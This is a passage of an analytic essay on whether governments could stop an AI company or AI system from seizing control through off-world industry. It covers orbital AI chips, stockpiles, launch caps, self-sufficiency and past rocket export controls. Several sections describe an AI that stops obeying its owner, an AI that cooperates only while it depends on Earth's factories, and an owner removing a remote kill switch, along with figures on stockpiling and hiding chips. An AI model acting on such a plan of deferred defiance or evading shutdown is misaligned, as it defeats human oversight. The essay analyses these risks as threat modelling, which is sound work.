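Starcloud, an American startup, launched a 60 kg satellite with an H100 on board in November 2025. A month later, the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini model and trained a very small language model in orbit. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the main aim was to test whether such a chip could work reliably in space. The flight showed that it could work for at least a month, but one chip can't establish a failure rate, because even a chip with a 9% chance of failing each year would usually survive its first year.

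Less powerful commercial chips have a longer record in orbit. NVIDIA (2026) says its products were first used for AI in orbit in 2018, and it lists a partner's flight-proven computer, built around a small Jetson module, that serves on five-year missions. China runs AI on its own satellites. Its Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 in operation and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit.

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, an orbital version of Nvidia's newest data-centre system. According to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), it holds 72 AI chips and should weigh a third as much as the system on the ground, not counting the satellite's solar panels and radiators. Nvidia hopes to launch it in 2027. Olšan, in *Nvidia se spojila s Muskem a chce s ním dobýt vesmír*, notes that Nvidia adapted its existing chips instead of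 designing new ones. The adapted chips rely on error correction and shielding, but error correction can't help when a particle permanently breaks a part.

If this works, ordinary AI chips are the input to watch in low Earth orbit. Their supply is also concentrated. *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) reports that SpaceX has committed exclusively to Nvidia hardware. Nvidia in turn depends on TSMC. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) names several other space companies working with Nvidia. However, export controls wouldn't stop American companies from putting these chips in orbit, because under US commercial launch law, launching a payload does not alone make it an export.

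A company that has the chips still needs a launch to put them in orbit. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026, partly from Nvidia, but Dina (2026) writes in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that the hard part is booking launches after SpaceX retires Falcon 9 in 2028.

### Higher orbits and the Moon

The radiation dose rises steeply with altitude. The table compares Forethought's dose estimates for chips behind 10 mm of aluminium with the doses at which the memory in Google's test first showed irregularities and at which the test ended.

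| Altitude | Dose per year (rad) | Dose in five years (rad) | Time to reach 2,000 rad | Time to reach 15,000 rad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 50 | 250 | 40 years | 300 years |
| 550 km | 150 | 750 | 13 years | 100 years |
| 800 km | 1,000 to 2,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 2 years | 7.5 to 15 years |

At 800 km the memory might therefore start to fail long before the end of a five-year mission. Thicker shielding would help, and it is cheap. Forethought estimates that launching a 20 mm shell would cost about $200,000, for a satellite carrying $9 million of chips.

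Accumulated dose is a relatively small problem on the Moon. China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 13 micrograys an hour in silicon, or roughly 12 rad a year, less than a tenth of the dose in Google's chosen orbit. But the Sun was quiet at the time, and a large solar storm can deliver much more within days. The Moon also has no global magnetic field to deflect heavy cosmic rays, so latch-up is a greater worry there. A cargo ship with electric thrusters might spend months crossing the radiation belts on the way. On the surface, the temperature swing from about 120°C by day to well below −100°C at night would strain soldered joints.

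Ordinary chips could still be used on the Moon. An operator could bury them under a metre or two of lunar soil, which would block most solar particles and keep the temperature fairly steady. It could also use a few slow, hardened chips to monitor many ordinary ones and restart them after errors. NASA was more cautious with Artemis I, its uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022. *Review of Artemis I Mission Radiation Challenges and Data* (Bailey, Gaza and colleagues, 2023) describes the formal process that engineers used to check whether the crew capsule's electronics could withstand radiation. A company sending cheap robots could accept far more failures than NASA could with a spacecraft meant for astronauts.

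The need for repair is probably the biggest difference between a five-year satellite and a lunar factory. A satellite's owner can plan to discard it, but a factory meant to grow for decades has to replace its chips. Nobody has tested how modern AI chips age in space over decades.

### Compute on Earth and compute off-world

AI compute matters to a seizure because an industry with no people in it needs machines to do the work of engineers and mechanics. AI models would design the equipment, plan the work, and run the robots that build and repair things. A rover needs much less computing and can drive on a very old processor.

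Much of the computing for space industry can happen on Earth. Designing a lunar furnace is ordinary computer work, and only the finished design has to reach the factory. Data centres on Earth can also direct work on the Moon, since a signal takes only about 1.3 seconds each way. The robots would need local chips to keep their balance and avoid collisions, but small chips might be enough. In the main asteroid belt, where a signal takes roughly 10 to 35 minutes each way, robots would have to make many more decisions for themselves.

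A government can reach the chips on Earth, so in principle it could stop a seizure by shutting down the data centres that direct it. But outsiders would struggle to tell which data centres those were. Designing space equipment might take only a small part of a large AI company's computing power, so a cap on the company's chips would hurt its other business first. The government might have to shut down the whole company, and it would have to do so before engineers sent the designs to the factory, because nobody could recall them after that.

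Compute that is already off-world doesn't depend on Earth in this way, although for now it would mostly be useful for inference. Training a leading model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that each link between satellites would need to carry around 10,000 gigabits per second, while commercial laser links carry 1 to 100. They propose to achieve faster links by flying satellites very close together, for example 81 within a kilometre of a central point, and have sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short distance in a laboratory. Until somebody does this in orbit, an off-world industry would probably run models that people had trained on Earth. If its radio links were cut, it could keep running those models but couldn't receive better ones.

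### How long a stock of chips would last

If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. With Forethought's figure of 9%, about 62% would still work after five years, and half after a little over seven.

The 9% annual loss rate is based on data from Earth. Meta recorded 419 failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s and attributed about 220 of them to the chips or their memory, which works out to about 9% of the chips per year. Some of those chips may have needed only a restart, so the true rate of permanent loss could be lower. In space, latch-up could push it higher. Half the stock would last 15 years at an annual loss rate of 4.5%, but only three and a half years at 18%.

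An owner can prepare for this by sending more chips than it needs. The table shows how many it would have to send for every 100 that must still work at the end. If all the chips run from the start, they wear out together. If the owner keeps spares switched off in a shielded store and they don't age there, it has to replace only about nine a year.

| Years without resupply | Share of the original stock still working | Chips to send, all running from the start | Chips to send, with spares that don't age |
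|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 160 | 145 |
| 10 | 39% | 257 | 190 |
| 20 | 15% | 659 | 280 |
| 30 | 6% | 1,693 | 370 |

Stockpiling would be easy for a factory of fixed size. Keeping 1,000 AI chips running for 20 years would take 2,800 chips. If each weighs 2 kg with its circuit board and costs $30,000, the supply would weigh under six tonnes and cost $84 million. Landing it on the Moon would require launching about 28 tonnes to low Earth orbit, a fifth of the cargo that SpaceX intends one Starship to carry. Inspectors could not count on noticing the chips among the other equipment.

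Growth is much harder to stockpile for. If the industry doubles every year and needs computing power in proportion to its size, a stock of chips ten times its initial need would run short in just under three years, and a stock a thousand times that need in less than nine. For a factory that begins with 1,000 chips, the larger stock would be a million chips, weighing 2,000 tonnes and costing $30 billion. A supply cut could therefore leave an industry able to run at its present size for decades but unable to keep growing.

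Advanced chips could be the last thing an off-world industry needs from Earth. They are extremely hard to make, and they account for so little of the industry's mass that a factory might build 99% of its added mass from local material and still import every AI chip. But refusing to supply chips would probably slow the industry without stopping it, because it could use simpler robots, have each AI chip direct more machines, or build crude chips of its own for routine tasks.

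Solar panels wear out at a similar rate. Forethought assumes the cheap silicon cells used on satellites lose 8% of their output each year in orbit, so after five years they would produce about two-thirds of their original power. Leicht describes the solar panel supply chain as more or less a Chinese monopoly. As long as orbital data centres need panels from Earth, China could restrict their growth even if American companies made all the chips.

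### Whether anyone could reach the chips

Leicht's larger worry is that governments lose physical access to chips when companies move them into orbit. If an AI company on the ground defied the government, officials could send in troops or cut off its electricity. If its chips were in orbit, they could only shoot down the satellites or hope that the company still obeyed court orders. If the AI running on the chips had stopped obeying the company, officials might have nobody to give orders to.

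Members of Congress have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to ensure such systems can be stopped, but Leicht argues that a law passed after launch won't help if the hardware has no switch. Leicht wants governments to require remote shutdown before large numbers of chips are launched, perhaps through a device that turns the chips off unless someone on Earth keeps renewing permission. Such a device would make even an owner with all the spare chips it needed dependent on Earth. Leicht also warns that the device would give whoever controlled it great power, and an owner planning a seizure would have good reason to remove it before launch.

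The loss of access may matter less while the owner is an ordinary company. Its satellites stay under the law of the country that registered them, and its staff, bank accounts and factories are still on Earth. A government could arrest its executives or stop its next launch. That would probably be enough to control a company that expects to keep doing business, but not one that believes it is about to grow beyond the government's control.

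Orbital data centres are also impossible to hide. One gigawatt of computing would need about eight square kilometres of solar panels, based on Forethought's figures for a large Starlink satellite, and more than a square kilometre of radiators, which glow in infrared. Leicht thinks this leaves satellites vulnerable to anyone with anti-satellite weapons, and suggests that other countries might build such weapons to deter a reckless AI project.

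Forethought is less sure that attackers have the advantage, because each interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars, a satellite costs only a few million to replace, and the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites. This comparison understates the defender's costs if each satellite carries $9 million of chips, as Forethought supposes in its discussion of shielding. Still, destroying thousands of satellites one at a time would be slow and prohibitively expensive, and it could leave low orbits unusable for everyone. The threat of such an attack is therefore believable against a few dozen satellites, but much less so against a full constellation.

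Existing anti-satellite missiles can hit targets in low orbits but can't reach chips on the Moon. If an operator buried those chips to shield them from radiation, they would also be hard to see from Earth, let alone destroy.

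## The point at which space industry no longer needs Earth

Refusing to sell rockets, propellant or chips can stop an off-world industry only while it still needs them. That need depends on the industry's closure, which is the share by mass of the machinery and parts for its growth and repair that it can make from local material. If a lunar factory with 90% closure adds 100 tonnes of machinery, it makes 90 tonnes from lunar soil and imports the other 10. The self-sufficiency threshold is the point after which cutting off supplies from Earth no longer stops the industry from growing. The control window is the period when a chokepoint exists and the industry has not yet passed that threshold.

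### Closure and independence

An industry with 99% closure could still be far from the threshold, because the missing 1% might be something every machine needs. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, sets a separate condition for each essential class of equipment, such as motors or sensors. Local production plus imports must at least equal the existing stock of that class, multiplied by the sum of its wear rate and its growth rate. Extra steel can't make up for missing sensors, so after a cut-off, the class with the least local production relative to what it needs would hold back everything else.

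An industry might also import parts it could make itself, because Earth's are cheaper or better. It could then pass the threshold while cargo ships were still arriving, and outsiders who counted the ships would probably think it still depended on Earth.

Passing the threshold is different from making a profit. A company could sell lunar oxygen profitably while importing every machine it used from Earth, and a government could pay for a self-sufficient industry that never earned anything.

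Space industry can become independent of Earth without any single factory being able to copy itself. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues avoid the term "self-replicator" for the lunar industry they model. They expect specialised sites to supply each other, as businesses do on Earth, so one laboratory might make all the computer chips on the Moon.

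An industry that needs no cargo from Earth might still need human operators there. In *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, NASA's Replicating Systems Concepts Team distinguished self-sufficiency ("closure") in matter, energy and information, and noted that a factory could build copies of itself while people on Earth directed the work. Turyshev calculates that 100 robots would require 50 operator-hours a day if each needed one half-hour intervention daily. A government could stop such an industry by cutting the radio link.

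### The engineering studies

In the summer of 1980, the NASA team designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a seed of 100 tonnes. Robots would pave the site, dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would use acid to extract metals and other materials. Other machines would cast and cut parts, then assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The team assumed that the seed could make another 100 tonnes of the same equipment in a year. Its estimates for the separate components totalled between 63 and 146 tonnes, including 15 to 76 tonnes for the chemical plant. The team described the design as a proof of principle.

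The team also wrote that the factory's output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years. These are working years, each taking two calendar years in the team's table. The figure assumes that every existing machine helps to build each new unit. If each unit instead makes only one copy of itself per working year, output after 20 calendar years is 51,200 tonnes, about a 24th as much.

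The 90% to 96% closure that people often attribute to this design comes from earlier studies of space factories that made other products instead of copies of themselves. The team's own closure calculation covered only chemical elements, and estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of equipment. A factory that used just 18 elements would need about 45 kg of soil to obtain all of them, while one that used 84, in the proportions of American industry, would need almost 3,000 kg. Either could get more than 90% of its mass from 14 kg of soil or less, but the rest would take so much more soil that the team thought importing it might make more sense. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes an earlier factory design with only 80% closure, so Earth would have to send a fifth of the mass of every new copy.

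Metzger and colleagues' 2013 model starts much smaller. The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth. This equipment is too simple to copy itself, so it makes cruder, heavier machines, which make better ones, until the sixth generation can make everything. Earth supplies all the advanced electronics at first, but lunar industry makes 90% of its own electronics in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. In the slower version of the model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into an industry of 156 tonnes, while in the faster version 41 tonnes grow into 40,000.

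Electronics make up about 5% of the mass of that first set. If lunar industry made everything else, closure would be about 95% without local electronics and 99.5% if it also made nine-tenths of the electronics. Even these small imports become a problem because they grow with the industry. In the model, the mass that Earth must launch rises exponentially if lunar industry never makes its own chips. Metzger and colleagues also warn that the first nation to control a self-sufficient industry would have a "perpetual lead in industrial power".

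The model's results depend heavily on how fast the machines work. It assumes each printer produces 0.5 kg of parts an hour, but the commercial printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those speeds, each generation might take ten years instead of two. Turyshev recalculated the output of the first set and got 24.5 tonnes a year under the original assumptions. If the printers make only 0.1 kg an hour, have power 40% of the time instead of 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, output falls to 2.24 tonnes a year. The second generation is 2.5 times as heavy as the first, so making one full set would then take almost nine years instead of nine months.

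Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) is far more ambitious. Jordan Stone adapted it to model the early growth of a Dyson swarm. The original plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which would supply about 3 gigawatts at the assumed efficiency. Machines use this power to mine the planet and make more collectors. Each batch takes five years, but the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four. They need no people and nothing from Earth, so Armstrong and Sandberg are assuming 100% closure without showing how to achieve it. They also give no mass for the mines, launchers and factories. For journeys to other galaxies, they consider self-copying machines that weigh anything from 30 grams to 500 tonnes, which suggests how little anyone knows about the minimum size.

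Some newer work is optimistic, such as Ellery (2022), *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes a lunar industry that recycles all its chemical reagents, and finds that adding material from asteroids would allow full closure. It favours simple machines because they need fewer kinds of parts. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes a 2016 plan in which a small lunar factory copies itself, makes parts for solar power satellites, and builds an electromagnetic launcher to send them to orbit.

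Turyshev is more cautious about how much local production would save at first. In one example, a plant makes 100 tonnes of products a year and imports only a tenth of that mass as materials. Over ten years it would replace 1,000 tonnes of imported products. But the plant, its power supply and its spare parts would also have to come from Earth, and the plant would take three years to reach full output. Total imports would come to 419 tonnes, so a plant that seems to have 90% closure would cut imports by only 58% in its first decade. Turyshev chose these figures for illustration, and no such plant exists.

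### What machines have done in space so far

Machines have made almost nothing from material found beyond Earth. The main exception is MOXIE, an experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover that produced oxygen from the Martian atmosphere at a peak rate of 12 grams an hour.

Astronauts on the International Space Station have printed plastic tools, and a European metal printer there had produced four samples by July 2026. These printers use material from Earth, so they don't raise closure. Turyshev estimates that printing a kilogram of usable parts could take 1.025 kg of imported material once waste and rejected parts are included, slightly more than sending the finished parts. Recycling worn-out parts could cut the imported material to about 0.2 kg, but a recycling machine on the station had trouble making its material bond properly.

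Robots have made more progress with repairs. Ground controllers use a robot called Dextre to replace batteries of about 100 kg on the outside of the station. A commercial spacecraft docked with an ageing satellite and provided its propulsion for five years. These skills would be useful in a lunar factory, but so far the robots have only swapped one Earth-made part for another. After problems with cost, technology and schedule, NASA cancelled a mission to service a satellite that was not designed for servicing.

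Researchers have tested other steps only on Earth. They have heated imitation lunar soil to 950°C to produce oxygen and mixed metals, though the metals may need further refining. In another experiment, three robots took about 100 hours to assemble a structure about a metre across from identical blocks. Nobody has made a machine part on the Moon from lunar material, so closure today is close to zero.

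### How a launch cap would limit growth

Suppose an industry has mass M, grows at rate g and has closure c. It adds gM tonnes a year and imports (1 − c)gM of them. If governments cap its imports at L tonnes a year, exponential growth ends when the industry needs exactly that much:

M = L / ((1 − c)g)

After that the industry can add only L/(1 − c) tonnes a year, so its growth is linear.

The caps on Starship flights at American launch sites allow about 21,750 tonnes a year. An industry that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. The table assumes that one project uses the whole allowance. The last column is for an industry on the Moon, where landing one tonne requires launching about five tonnes to low Earth orbit.

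| Closure | Mass when exponential growth ends (tonnes) | Growth after that (tonnes a year) | Mass when exponential growth ends on the Moon (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 314,000 | 217,500 | 63,000 |
| 99% | 3.1 million | 2.2 million | 630,000 |
| 99.9% | 31 million | 22 million | 6.3 million |

At 90% closure, the cap would greatly slow growth, but only after the industry weighed about 750 times as much as the International Space Station. From then on, the cap would increase the time needed to reach 10 million tonnes from about five years to about 45. At 99% closure, it would delay reaching that mass by only about a year and a half.

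This is why a cap must limit growth early. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would take more than nine years to reach even the smallest mass in the table, and the cap wouldn't slow it before then. Each tenfold cut in the share of imports lets the industry grow exponentially for another 3.3 years.

A cap on cargo would have to be very low to stop growth early. To end lunar industry's exponential growth at 1,000 tonnes, governments would have to limit landed cargo to about 69 tonnes a year at 90% closure, or 7 tonnes at 99%. Landing 7 tonnes takes about 35 tonnes in low Earth orbit, less than a quarter of the cargo that SpaceX intends one Starship to carry. Applying that limit to all launches would close most of the space industry. Governments would need a separate limit for cargo bound for a particular project, and would have to be able to identify that cargo.

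The formula also treats closure as fixed, but an industry would try to raise it. If an industry halves the imported share of its growth every time it doubles in size, its imports never rise. A 100-tonne factory with 90% closure would import about 7 tonnes a year at first, and the same amount when it weighed a million tonnes. Even the faster version of Metzger and colleagues' model needs only 41 tonnes on the Moon, or about 205 tonnes in low Earth orbit, which two Starships could carry. A launch cap is therefore mainly useful against an industry that imports most of its machinery or gets stuck at a fixed level of closure, and nearly useless against one that quickly learns to replace its imports.

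### Stockpiles and wear

An owner who expected a cut-off could store parts in advance. If we ignore wear, a stock of S tonnes supports S/(1 − c) tonnes of growth at closure c, so 10,000 tonnes of parts at 99% closure would allow another million tonnes. An industry that weighed 100,000 tonnes and doubled every year would use up this stock in about three and a half years, by which time it would be eleven times as large.

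Under the present caps, launching 10,000 tonnes to low Earth orbit would take less than six months. Landing the same stock on the Moon would take more than two years, even if SpaceX launched nothing else. A government could notice in that time, but it would also have to recognise that the owner was storing the parts instead of using them.

The stock must contain the right mix of parts. If an industry has enough motors for ten years but enough sensors for only two, it can't use most of the motors. If the industry doubles every year, doubling even a large stock extends its growth by only about one year.

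If a fraction d of the equipment wears out each year, the industry needs (1 − c)(g + d)M tonnes of imports. Wear adds little to this total while the industry is growing fast. An industry that doubles annually needs about 7% more imports if 5% of its equipment wears out each year, the rate that Turyshev assumes for the power system in the example plant.

Wear matters much more once a cap has slowed growth, because replacements take up more and more of the permitted cargo. Growth stops when the industry's mass reaches L/((1 − c)d). With 5% wear and the cap of 21,750 tonnes, that limit is 4.35 million tonnes at 90% closure, so the industry would never reach the 10 million tonnes in the earlier example. At 99% closure, the limit is 43.5 million tonnes.

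A complete cut-off would be harsher still. An industry below the threshold would stop growing when its stock of Earth-made inputs ran out, then shrink as machines failed. It could repair some machines with parts from old ones, but recycling would help less with growth, since a young industry has few old machines to recycle.

### The imports hardest to replace

A limit on tonnes is a poor way to control the most important imports, because many of them are light. The order in this table is a judgement and could change with the industry's location.

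| Rank | Import | Why it is hard to replace | Possible ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced chips | Factories need extreme precision and thousands of specialised inputs | Simpler chips or a large stock |
| 2 | Precision bearings, sensors and measuring instruments | Small errors can ruin them, and making them requires other precise machines | Looser tolerances and more spares |
| 3 | Scarce elements | Lunar soil contains very little carbon, nitrogen or copper | Polar ice, asteroids or substitute materials |
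| 4 | Some acids, catalysts and plastics | They require long chains of chemical production | Recycling or mineral substitutes |

Chips are by far the hardest Earth-made input to replace in space. One of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines weighs 165 tons, more than the NASA team's entire seed, which included only about 3 tonnes of equipment for making electronics. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to be less dense than those from Earth. Cruder chips could control pumps and furnaces but would be poorly suited to running the AI models that manage a large industry without people, so the industry would need more help from human operators.

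Lunar soil has plenty of iron and aluminium, but bearings and sensors are still difficult to make because a factory must shape parts accurately and then detect the bad ones. Turyshev gives an example in which 2% of parts have a dangerous defect and inspectors catch 99% of those. A batch of 1,000 accepted parts still has a 19% chance of containing at least one dangerous part. To bring that below 1%, inspectors would have to catch more than 99.95% of the defects. A factory that couldn't make good measuring instruments would gradually lose the ability to make good machines.

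Which elements are scarce depends on where the factory is. The NASA team's figures for the Moon's dark plains put carbon at 104 parts per million and copper at about 14. At the 93% extraction efficiency the team assumed, producing one tonne of carbon would require about 10,000 tonnes of soil, and one tonne of copper about 75,000. Aluminium wire can replace much of the copper. Ice near the lunar poles contains carbon and nitrogen, and some asteroids are rich in carbon, so a factory in the right place might operate without importing either element.

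Chemicals come last because a factory can reuse many of them. The NASA team's chemical plant would use hydrofluoric acid, and lunar soil contains little fluorine, so the plant would have to recover nearly all the acid after each use. Plastics are a bigger problem. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) points out that almost all electrical insulation on Earth is made from them. The NASA team planned to wrap aluminium wire in spun basalt instead. Marinko calls mineral insulation brittle and heavy, and says that applying it to fine wire needs entirely different processes.

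Refusing to supply chips would hurt a nearly self-sufficient space industry far more than limiting the tonnage launched from Earth would. But an owner with enough spare chips could still keep a factory running for decades, as long as the factory did not grow.

### How far away the threshold might be

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist who has worked in industrial process engineering, doubts that the last few percent of closure is a minor detail. On Earth, companies concentrate ore with the help of gravity, water and air, then melt it in furnaces whose heat-resistant linings were made in other furnaces. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop for a space factory at the level of actual industrial processes. The items still imported from Earth are also the hardest to make. Marinko suspects that fitting a chip factory into even a 100-tonne seed "may be the entire problem".

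Marinko is writing about interstellar probes, and a lunar industry would have an easier task because the Moon has some gravity and Earth could send the first furnaces and replace whatever broke. One reader replied that a chemist who had worked on space metallurgy, including furnace linings, thought the processes would take a decade or two to develop. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the problem of linings is solvable. The objection about chips and precision parts is much stronger, because early help from Earth doesn't explain how the industry would manage without it later.

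The NASA team argued that full closure must be possible because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts, and a finite number of machines can make them. This is true, but the set of machines might be nearly as large as Earth's whole economy. The team said the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. China's experience also supports the sceptics, because it still can't match ASML's best machines despite its enormous manufacturing industry and years of strong motivation. However, an off-world industry could settle for much older chips, while China is trying to compete with the best.

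The main reply to the sceptics is that AI and robotics will shorten the path to self-sufficiency. Metzger and colleagues expected that after a couple of decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, expects dependence on Earth to fall in stages, with precision parts among the last imports. Potapov thinks much better robotics and planning could make a self-sufficient machine industry nearly achievable within several decades to a century. It could come much sooner if AI does a century of research in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

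AI would probably help most with designing factories, working out the detailed processes that Marinko finds missing, and replacing human operators. It would help less when the industry has to wait for something physical. In one of Turyshev's examples, faster diagnosis cuts a repair from 18 hours to 11. If the repair must also wait 30 days for a part, the same improvement cuts the total from 738 hours to 731. Testing how a bearing wears over ten years on the Moon may also be hard to speed up, although engineers can get some of the answer earlier by testing under harsher conditions.

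Turyshev thinks plants that process local resources could plausibly operate within 10 to 20 years, and that broad industry would take further decades. Without AI that can do most engineering research, these estimates seem about right, and space industry is probably not close to independence from Earth. With such AI, controls on Earth-made inputs could stop working much sooner, but nobody has enough evidence to say how much sooner. The best sign of progress would be a factory that can replace its own hardest-to-make parts, since total tonnage is a poor measure of what a factory still needs from Earth.

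The owner's cooperation while its space industry still needs Earth might be a poor guide to what it would do afterwards. Potapov argues that an advanced AI system would have good reason to cooperate with people while it relied on their factories, because a conflict would cut off the supplies it needed to become independent. Potapov considers this encouraging, since it would give people longer to oversee the system. A company or government that planned a seizure would have the same incentive to cooperate until it no longer needed supplies from Earth.

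## How long past controls on rockets lasted

The control window is the period in which refusing to supply an input from Earth can still stop a seizure. It ends as soon as the would-be seizer finds another supplier, can make the input itself, or no longer needs it for its industry in space.

There is a fair amount of historical evidence about the search for another supplier, but none about self-sufficiency in space, which no industry there has come close to achieving. Since the 1960s governments, usually that of the United States, have refused rockets, rocket technology or satellite parts to countries that wanted them. Two measurements are useful in each case: the years from the refusal until the target had a substitute, and the years from the start of the target's own programme until that same point. The first can overstate how long a substitute takes to develop, because a country may wait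 decades before it tries.

### Symphonie and Ariane

In 1968 France and West Germany asked NASA to launch Symphonie, two experimental communications satellites. In October of that year NASA agreed to launch them for a fee, provided both sides treated them as experimental. Any later commercial service would have to follow the rules of Intelsat, the American-dominated body that ran the first global satellite network. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the policy was meant to prevent Europe from building satellites that would compete with American ones.

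Symphonie's managers took this as a refusal to launch anything commercial and chose the European rocket Europa II. It failed in November 1971, and its backers cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union couldn't offer a launch before 1976. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American conditions, and NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975.

By then European governments had decided, in July 1973, to build Ariane. It first flew in December 1979, 11 years after NASA's conditional offer and almost six and a half years after the decision. Intelsat itself ordered an Ariane launch before the rocket had flown, according to a recollection in Via Satellite. By the mid-1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

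The American conditions probably hastened the decision to build Ariane. Europe's space research organisation had agreed to prefer European rockets only if they cost no more than 125% of the foreign price. If the United States refused a launch, however, the organisation would pay the full cost of using a European rocket, including development. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later argued that France could never have got Ariane approved if the United States had sold launches for the two Symphonie satellites without conditions.

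However, Europe's own politics explain much of the wait before 1973. Venditti (2019) describes how "byzantine" industrial, financial and political policies hampered earlier European rocket projects. Britain preferred to rely on American rockets, and West Germany lost interest in a European one after Europa II failed. Both agreed to support a European rocket in a deal that also funded the projects they wanted. Ariane's designers avoided anything that needed a technical breakthrough, and France had been launching small satellites on its own rocket since 1965. Europe therefore already knew most of what it needed when it began the six and a half years of work it took to catch up.

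### The missile regime and India's engine

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement to restrict exports of missile technology. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) explains that the regime also affects space programmes because the same rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead. The MTCR's strictest rules cover rockets that can carry 500 kg for 300 km or more, including practically every satellite launcher. Members apply the guidelines through their own export laws.

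India came into conflict with the regime over a cryogenic engine. Such engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and get more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than engines that burn ordinary fuels. India wanted one for the upper stage of the GSLV, a rocket for launching communications satellites. In January 1991 its space agency, ISRO, signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two engines and the technology to make more. Soviet engineers had developed the original engine in the 1960s for a Moon rocket.

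In May 1992, the US State Department said that all members of the Missile Technology Control Regime considered Russia's deal to supply India with rocket engines and the technology to make them inconsistent with the regime's guidelines, according to a statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States sanctioned Russia's Glavkosmos and the Indian Space Research Organisation, but a report in the same archive quotes an official saying that it could waive the sanctions if the parties ended the deal. Russia gave way in 1993 and withheld the technology, but it agreed to supply seven finished engines, as FlightGlobal reported.

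An Indian cryogenic engine first flew successfully on 5 January 2014, according to a government answer in the Lok Sabha (2014), the lower house of India's parliament. That was more than 20 years after Russia backed out. ISRO had started work on the engine in 1994, and its first flight test failed in April 2010, according to an earlier answer to the Lok Sabha.

The refusal explains only part of India's delay. Frontline reports that a French company had once offered India its cryogenic technology for a thousandth of the price it wanted a decade later, but ISRO declined so that its engineers could concentrate on other rockets. Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project* also blames the jailing of the project's director, whom police arrested in 1994 on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. An article in The Space Review attributes the delay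 to the difficulty of the technology, not to money or leadership.

Japan got American technology for other parts of its rockets but developed its own cryogenic engine, which flew in 1986 after about nine years. This suggests that a country can develop such an engine without foreign help in less than 20 years, though India, which was much poorer than Japan, might not have been as quick.

India also never lost access to space. The Russian engines flew on its rockets from 2001 to 2010, and it bought Ariane launches for heavier satellites. The refusal kept Indian engineers for two decades from learning how to make the engine, but within eight years India had a rocket that used the Russian-made version. A holder that wants to keep someone out of space would have to refuse finished products and launches as well as technology.

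The motive for a control also affects whether other suppliers go along. Thakur (2014) mentions reports that the United States objected for commercial reasons. The military case was fairly weak, since very cold propellants are awkward to store and handle. Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) notes that these drawbacks have kept liquid oxygen out of modern ballistic missiles.

### South Korea's agreed limits

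The restriction that lasted longest was one its target had agreed to. In 1979 South Korea accepted a 180 km limit on the range of its missiles. *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021) explains that the United States provided missile technology in return because it wanted to keep South Korea from building a nuclear force. The two governments loosened the limits in 2001, 2012, 2017 and 2020, and ended them in May 2021, after 42 years.

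Until July 2020 the agreement also restricted solid-fuel space rockets, which are quick to prepare and can be cheap for small satellites but are also well suited to missiles. South Korea turned to liquid fuel, though one of its officials compared launching small satellites on liquid-fuel rockets to delivering a bowl of noodles with a 10-ton truck, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The country's first successful satellite launcher, Naro-1, had a Russian first stage and a small South Korean solid-fuel stage, and reached orbit in January 2013 after two failures. The all-Korean Nuri, which burns a type of kerosene with liquid oxygen, reached orbit in June 2022, about 12 years after the project began.

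The restriction on solid fuel seems to have had a real effect. In December 2023, less than three and a half years after it ended, a mainly solid-fuel South Korean rocket put a small satellite into orbit. But the restriction also led South Korea to develop large liquid-fuel engines, which are more useful for heavy launch. The country is still far from heavy launch. *Nuri rocket successfully completes 5th flight* (Nam, 2026) reports that Nuri carried 15 satellites weighing about 1,071 kg in total on its fifth flight, in October 2026, and released 14 of them. SpaceX intends one Starship to carry about 140 times as much.

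### Satellites without American parts

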